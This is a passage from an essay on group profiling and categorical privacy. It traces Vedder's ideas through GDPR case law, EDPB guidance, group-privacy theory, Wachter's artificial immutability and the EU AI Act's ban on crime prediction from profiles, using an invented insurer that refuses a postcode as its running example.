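Bun and colleagues prove that differential privacy guarantees demographic coherence if ε is small enough, though the values their proof requires are probably too small for many practical uses. They also prove that demographic coherence does not guarantee differential privacy. Their counterexample is an algorithm that shuffles a single yes-or-no column and publishes it, which reveals exactly how many people have the attribute but not who they are. The algorithm offers no differential privacy, yet it satisfies demographic coherence for a large enough dataset.

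Vedder's insurer does much the same when it counts the sedative users and drops the names. The rule "refuse everyone in this postcode" gives the same score to residents in both halves of the data, so the distance between the halves is zero. Bun and colleagues try to separate what a publication reveals about the particular people in it from the demographic patterns they represent. They address only what it reveals about those people, while Vedder's complaint is about the patterns.

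### From the directive to the GDPR

European law has likewise always limited data rights to personal data, as the 1995 directive did. Vedder's list of the directive's rights leaves out Article 15, which let people refuse significant decisions based solely on automated evaluation of, for example, their creditworthiness. That right covered the decision about a person as well as the record, so the gap in protection was somewhat smaller than he suggested.

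The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, kept the definition of personal data and turned Article 15 into Article 22. In 2018 Vedder conceded that a group profile can become personal data once someone applies it to an identifiable person, but he added that applying it is often a separate step, in which people interpret the output and decide what to do. This matters because Article 22 covers only decisions based solely on automated processing. An insurer could try to avoid it by having an employee sign each refusal.

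The concession is consistent with *Nowak* (2017), a case about a trainee accountant's exam script. The EU Court of Justice held that information can relate to a person through its content, purpose or effect, which the law firm Lewis Silkin (2026) describes as a well-established test. The content of the 10% figure is not about any particular resident, but when an insurer uses the figure to refuse a named applicant, it relates to that applicant through its purpose and effect.

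In its *SCHUFA* judgment of December 2023, the Court made it harder to avoid Article 22 by having a person sign off on an automated result. A lender had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. Much as Vedder describes, the agency places a person in a group of people with comparable characteristics and predicts that the person will behave as the group did. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied a number and that the lender made the decision. The Court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision under Article 22 if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the applicant might be unable to find out how the score was calculated, since the agency would not count as the decision-maker and the lender does not know the method.

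Article 22 permits such decisions in some cases, such as with explicit consent, but the applicant can then usually demand human review and contest the decision. These rights are more useful to a healthy resident of the refused postcode than any right to inspect a file, because they offer a chance to show that the profile misdescribes them, but they do not oblige the insurer to stop using postcodes.

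The regulation probably still does not cover skipping a street in a mailing or selling a profile without names, because the insurer need not identify anyone to do either. It probably does not cover the stigma that can follow when a newspaper prints a profile, either. Making a profile from care records does count as processing personal data, so the insurer needs a legal basis for it, but the regulation applies little to the finished profile until somebody uses it on a person.

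### The law in late 2026

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU countries' data protection authorities, applied the same division to AI models in its Opinion 28/2024. A model trained on personal data counts as anonymous only if the likelihood of extracting data about the people in the training set, or of obtaining it through queries, is insignificant. If a model passes, the regulation does not apply to the model itself, but it does apply to any personal data the user then enters. Like differential privacy, this test protects the people whose data was used in training, so a model that has learned only that residents of one postcode are a bad risk could pass.

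The Court's judgment in *EDPS v SRB* of 4 September 2025 may have made the data used to build profiles easier to obtain. After the rescue of Banco Popular Español in 2017, as PPC Land recounts, the EU's Single Resolution Board sent comments from affected shareholders to the consultancy Deloitte with codes in place of names. According to Joshi, Brookes and Young, the Court held that the same pseudonymised dataset can be personal data for one organisation and anonymous for another. The comments were not group profiles, since each came from one person. But a company that receives coded medical records, and has no reasonable means of identifying the patients, might now search the records for group profiles without the GDPR applying to it.

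The EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), a draft from July that was open for comment until the end of October, build on this judgment. According to the law firm William Fry, one of their criteria for anonymous data is that nobody can draw an inference from the data that is "both specific and meaningful". Group figures can fail this test. Freshfields, another law firm, gives the example of a company that reports paying its engineers €550,000 in total. Anyone who knows from internal reports that five of the six earn €480,000 between them can work out that the sixth earns €70,000. A rate of 10% among 1,000 residents allows no such deduction about any of them, so the postcode profile would probably count as anonymous.

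The definition of personal data is also under negotiation. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital law. White reports in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* that one change would have amended the definition so that data did not necessarily count as personal just because someone could use them to identify an individual. The EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor objected in a joint opinion. They wrote that the definition "should say what personal data is, instead of what it is not", as quoted by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.

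On 21 October 2026 the member states agreed to keep the existing definition and add rules on pseudonymisation. Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, reports that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against this position, and that the European Parliament should settle its own in February, after which the institutions can negotiate a final text. An earlier compromise from September stated outright that pseudonymised data are not personal data for an organisation that cannot identify the individual (Tar, 2026, *EU governments revise GDPR pseudonymized data rules in new digital package compromise*). The member states' first draft had dropped the Commission's changes to Article 22, according to *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) by EDRi, a network of digital rights groups.

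The dispute is about coded records of individuals, and nobody in it proposes extending the definition to statistics about groups. A narrower definition would give companies more freedom to search these records for group profiles. Keeping the current definition would preserve the limits on that search, but the law would still not cover the finished postcode profile until an insurer applied it to someone it could identify.

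## What others built on it: group privacy and algorithmic fairness

In the 1998 article, Vedder proposed addressing this problem by regulating the profiles themselves and how organisations select people. He did not expect better rules on personal data to solve it. Later writers asked whether the profiled group should have rights of its own, and whether discrimination law could cover groups it does not yet recognise.

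### Vedder's remedies

Vedder starts from two norms of social justice. The first is a necessary level of provision, which requires a society to decide what goods every citizen must be able to obtain. The second is equality of opportunity, where Vedder asks whether it is acceptable to exclude people in advance because of a property that others falsely attribute to them.

These norms protect different people. In the invented postcode, equality of opportunity as Vedder describes it supports only the complaint of the 900 adults, out of 1,000, who do not use sedatives. If life insurance is a necessary provision, the 100 users also have a claim to it, however accurate the profile is. Vedder does not say which goods are necessary, and people could reasonably disagree about life insurance.

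The mildest remedy is to make profiling visible, since people can criticise a profile only if they know that it exists and what it is for. A legislature or a self-regulating industry could then ban particular uses, for example by allowing risk profiles in epidemiology but forbidding insurers to select customers with them. A society could also reconsider selection itself, for instance by ending health selection for insurance and the market reforms that make it attractive. If all this failed, it could ban the production of some profiles, which Vedder compares to banning the manufacture of axes as well as hitting people with them.

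Banning particular uses of profiles separates useful epidemiology from refusing people insurance, which the definition of categorical privacy could not do. But Vedder also suggests keeping epidemiological profiles from the public. That would have kept Mary from being frightened about the car and the dog, but also kept smokers from learning why they should quit.

Ending health selection goes further than banning group profiles. An insurer that may not use postcodes but may still ask about sedatives will accept the postcode's 900 non-users and refuse its 100 users. If it may not select on health at all, it has to accept everyone and spread the cost. Suppose a user costs the insurer €300 a year on average and a non-user €100. With 1,050 users among the city's 20,000 adults, a single premium would have to be €110.50. Refusing all 1,000 people in the postcode would lower it to €110, saving everyone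 else 50 cents a year.

The saving would be larger if people in the postcode were less healthy. Where insurance is voluntary, a single premium attracts people who expect to claim and puts off those who don't, which drives the premium up. Ending selection therefore works best where cover is compulsory.

Vedder leaned towards regulating how profiles are used, because he feared it would be extraordinarily difficult to stop organisations from making them. He accepted that this would leave many of the immaterial effects, such as stigma, in place. As in 1997, he wanted organisations to examine their own profiling, but he now gave the public and the legislature a role too.

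### Accountability

By 2017 Vedder was putting less emphasis on bans. In a paper with the legal scholar Laurens Naudts, he followed the GDPR's tendency to permit useful processing and hold organisations accountable for it. Vedder and Naudts define accountability as the ability to justify decisions with good reasons before a forum of persons or organisations. They cite the 1999 article for the point that people can be judged unfairly as members of a group with no obvious trait in common.

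Vedder and Naudts argue that under the GDPR, an organisation answers mainly to the people whose data it processes. But a profile can also affect people whose data nobody collected, such as job applicants. An organisation may be unable to explain a decision that builds on another organisation's algorithm, and it cannot foresee every effect of a search for unexpected patterns. They therefore want accountability after the fact as well as impact assessments beforehand. They also doubt that a supervisory authority concerned only with data protection would notice when someone's credit score began to affect their other opportunities. They propose involving companies, NGOs, ethicists and technical experts, perhaps with separate authorities for sectors where the risks have become clear.

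In the 2018 paper, Vedder suggests that organisations could be required to keep records, assess impacts and report to an authority even when they process no personal data. Companies, NGOs, ethicists and lawyers would have seats on this authority. It could examine the postcode profile before an insurer applied it to anyone, which data protection law does not provide for. But Vedder does not say what standard the authority should apply or whether it could forbid a use. Insurers and patients' groups could agree on every fact about the profile and still disagree about whether to allow it, though with the two norms of 1998 they would at least know what they disagreed about.

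### A right for the algorithmic group

Brent Mittelstadt, who works on data ethics at Oxford, drew a different conclusion in 2017. He cites Vedder's 1999 article for the observation that profilers care about individuals only insofar as they resemble others. He argues that a group formed by an algorithm should itself hold a limited right to privacy.

One of Mittelstadt's examples is a group of dog owners in Wales aged 38 to 40 who exercise regularly. An insurer might offer them a better rate. Such a group often lasts only briefly, but while it exists, its members' behaviour jointly determines how others see it. If one member defaults on a loan, a lender may raise its estimate of the risk for all of them.

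Mittelstadt takes his grounds from Luciano Floridi, a philosopher who holds that information about people is part of what makes them who they are. On this view, privacy is immunity from unknown, undesired or unintentional changes to one's identity. Floridi compares a breach to kidnapping, although the observer takes only a copy of the information. Mittelstadt's extension to groups runs roughly as follows:

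1. Information about a person constitutes that person's identity, so adding to it without consent breaches their privacy even if no further harm follows.
2. A profiled group also has an identity, which consists of the rules that define it and the predictions about its members. This is more than the sum of the members' own identities.
3. A group that cannot act and does not know it exists can still be a "moral patient", meaning something whose interests others ought to respect.
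4. The group can therefore have a right to the integrity of its identity, which others would have to protect on its behalf.

In its strong form, this right would give its holders control over the profiling. Mittelstadt considers a moderate form more practical, where profilers keep them informed and accept their oversight. A weak form would only create a non-binding duty to educate people about profiling.

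American class actions are one model for exercising the right. The owners of a car model with faulty safety harnesses are not an organised group until a plaintiff sues on behalf of them all. A legislature could also forbid certain kinds of profile in advance. Mittelstadt admits that both models have problems. People cannot sue over a profile they have never heard of, one highly motivated member may not represent the others, and a broad ban may block useful research.

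Representation answers Vedder's objection that the people in a profile cannot organise themselves, but not the objection that the harm falls on individuals. The second step of the argument is also doubtful for newly created groups. An insurer that groups the Welsh dog owners for the first time does not alter an existing group, and it is hard to see how creating a group could violate its right to keep its identity. Mittelstadt calls his conclusion tentative and says that if such groups cannot hold rights, the protection would have to rest on the rights of individuals or on duties of data processors.

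Each view nevertheless protects something that the other does not. Mittelstadt's right covers a profile that harms nobody, and one that an insurer builds from air quality measurements, while Vedder's 1997 definition excludes both. Categorical privacy protects a member against the rest of the group. Suppose an insurer learns from its records that most residents of a postcode are young, gives every resident a discount and stops offering home-care insurance there. A representative might accept this profile on the group's behalf because most residents gain from it. An elderly resident who wanted home-care insurance would then have no complaint under the group's right, but could have one under Vedder's definition.

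Taylor, Floridi and van der Sloot (2017) collect other positions in *Group Privacy*. They ask whether theorists can move from "their" privacy, meaning that of a group's members, to "its" privacy, meaning that of the group itself. Their starting point, that data analysis targets types of people rather than individuals, resembles Vedder's, although they trace the book to a conversation in Oxford in 2014.

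The contributors disagree about what a group is. Some write about political collectives or ethnic groups, and others about groups that algorithms create. Some define a group by a common threat of harm, others by a shared reason for wanting privacy. How plausible a group right is depends partly on which kind of group is meant. An ethnic group, for example, exists before anyone profiles it, so a profiler can change how others see it, and the objection about newly created groups does not apply.

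### Dog owners and discrimination law

Discrimination law already protects people as members of groups, usually on the basis of listed grounds such as sex, ethnicity, religion and age. This may make it seem better suited to Vedder's complaint than privacy law, but Vedder and Naudts object that algorithms can divide people by countless features not on any such list. They propose a broader notion of "unfair differentiation".

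Wachter's *The Theory of Artificial Immutability* (2022) examines this gap in detail. Some of the unprotected groups are easy to understand, like dog owners and video gamers. Others are defined by mouse movements or the pixels in a picture, and ordinary language has no words for them. Wachter reports that lenders have assessed people by how fast they scroll through a website, and that Dutch insurers have charged more for flats whose addresses contain certain combinations of numbers and letters, such as 4A. The Dutch example is milder than what Vedder feared in 1997, since the address raised the price but did not lead to a refusal.

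The EU Court of Justice has been reluctant to add to the list of protected grounds. It held that obesity counts only where it amounts to a disability, and that chronic sickness is not a ground in its own right. In *Parris*, a man's civil partner could not get a survivor's pension because the couple had not formed their partnership before the man turned 60, although the law did not allow them to do so then. The Court refused to recognise a combined ground of age and sexual orientation. Wachter reasonably concludes that the Court is unlikely to protect dog owners.

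Statistical tests of fairness often have the same limitation, because they compare groups that somebody has named in advance. One common test compares the share of men a system accepts with the share of women it accepts. If half the adults in each of the invented city's 20 postcodes are women, an insurer that refuses one postcode refuses 5% of the women and 5% of the men. The insurer passes the test even though it turns away 900 people for a trait they lack.

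Wachter's solution starts from what discrimination law is for. On Wachter's reading, most theories agree that people should be able to plan their lives and have access to goods such as education, work, credit and housing. Decisions based on immutable traits are suspect because people can do nothing about those traits. Wachter argues that profiling creates "artificial immutability", meaning traits that people cannot control in practice, for five reasons:

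- **Opacity:** applicants do not know what the criterion is.
- **Vagueness:** a bank says that online behaviour counts, but not which behaviour is good.
- **Instability:** the criterion changes as the system learns.
- **Involuntariness and invisibility:** the system records things like eye movements, which people barely control or notice.
- **Lack of a social concept:** the criterion corresponds to nothing that people have a name for.

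Transparency solves only part of this problem. A job applicant who learns that software is tracking their eyes during an interview still can't choose the right way to move them. Wachter therefore also wants organisations to show in advance that their data and inferences are acceptable, relevant and reliable, and people to be able to challenge unreasonable inferences afterwards.

Lack of control explains only part of what is wrong with the postcode profile, though. If the insurer published a list of refused postcodes and kept it unchanged for years, people could take it into account when choosing where to live. Wachter's five conditions would mostly disappear, but the insurer would still be refusing the same 900 people. A serious illness is also usually beyond the patient's control, yet it gives a life insurer better evidence than a postcode does. Wachter allows immutable criteria with a proven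 connection to the decision, such as good eyesight for pilots. This exception returns to Vedder's concern about whether the evidence fits the person.

Wachter draws on Mittelstadt, but a long footnote on pioneering work about such groups does not mention Vedder. So any influence from the 1999 article is probably indirect.

### Luck and arbitrariness

Naudts proposed another standard in a 2017 conference paper, which Vedder cited a year later. According to its title, the paper uses luck egalitarianism as a lens for evaluating algorithmic decisions. Luck egalitarians hold that nobody should be worse off because of things that are not their fault or choice. They often distinguish brute luck, which happens to people without their choosing the risk, from option luck, the outcome of a gamble they chose to take.

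If an insurer charges Mary more for owning her car and her dog, her bad luck is brute luck. She chose them, but she could not have known that they would count, so she took no gamble. The same theory supports the 100 sedative users if they did not choose the condition they take sedatives for. The theory therefore gives an objection to health selection in general, even when the insurer assesses each applicant individually. This objection is broader than Vedder's complaint about deindividualization requires, but it fits his proposal to reconsider selection itself.

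Relational egalitarians reject this focus on luck. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Justice and Bad Luck*, they think that justice is a matter of equal social relations and that people preoccupied with bad luck misunderstand it.

Naudts and Vedder (2025), in *Fairness and Artificial Intelligence*, give this criticism considerable weight. They begin with the idea that a fair procedure is one that is not arbitrary. Following Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman, they consider three meanings of "arbitrary": unpredictable, unconstrained by rules set beforehand, and irrational. A published rule that refuses everyone in one postcode is arbitrary in none of these senses. Applicants can predict the result, the insurer follows a rule, and the 10% figure provides a reason for the rule. Naudts and Vedder conclude that a consistent and reasoned procedure can still put people at an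 unacceptable disadvantage. Judging whether it is fair also requires a view of how society ought to be.

The chapter's relational examples include risk scores in the Dutch childcare benefits system, which relied on the prejudiced assumption that ethnic minorities and people in poverty were more likely to commit fraud. On the relational view, such a system wrongs people by misrepresenting and "deindividualizing" them, regardless of the outcome. The latter word is close to Vedder's term from the 1990s, although the chapter does not cite the 1999 article.

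The relational view is less convincing for another of their examples, a lender that judges applicants by their keystrokes. Nobody looks down on people with a certain typing rhythm, because nobody knows who they are. The main harm is the loss of credit, which equality of opportunity explains better. Naudts and Vedder suggest that anyone who wants fair opportunity or equal standing for all should scrutinise every interference with either, including when it affects groups that society does not recognise.

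### Predicting crime from a profile

In one area, EU law comes close to requiring what Vedder wanted. Since 2 February 2025, the AI Act has prohibited using AI to assess a person's risk of committing a crime solely from profiling or from their personality traits and characteristics. The Act's preamble says that people should be judged on their actual behaviour. It lists place of residence and type of car among the characteristics that are insufficient, and both also appear in Vedder's examples. Police may still use AI to support a human assessment that is already based on objective, verifiable facts linked to a crime.

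The preamble bases the rule on the presumption of innocence, which is much older than Vedder's argument, so the resemblance is not evidence of his influence. The rule is also narrow, since the word "solely" leaves room for systems that combine a profile with other evidence. It concerns risk assessments of persons, so it does not normally cover a forecast that burglaries will increase in a neighbourhood, even if the police then stop more people who live there.

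The prohibition does not cover insurance either. The Act allows AI that assesses risks and sets prices for individuals in life and health insurance, but classifies it as high-risk, which brings duties such as risk management and human oversight. Naudts and Vedder warn that the Act gives providers of high-risk systems and technical standards bodies considerable power over what counts as fair.
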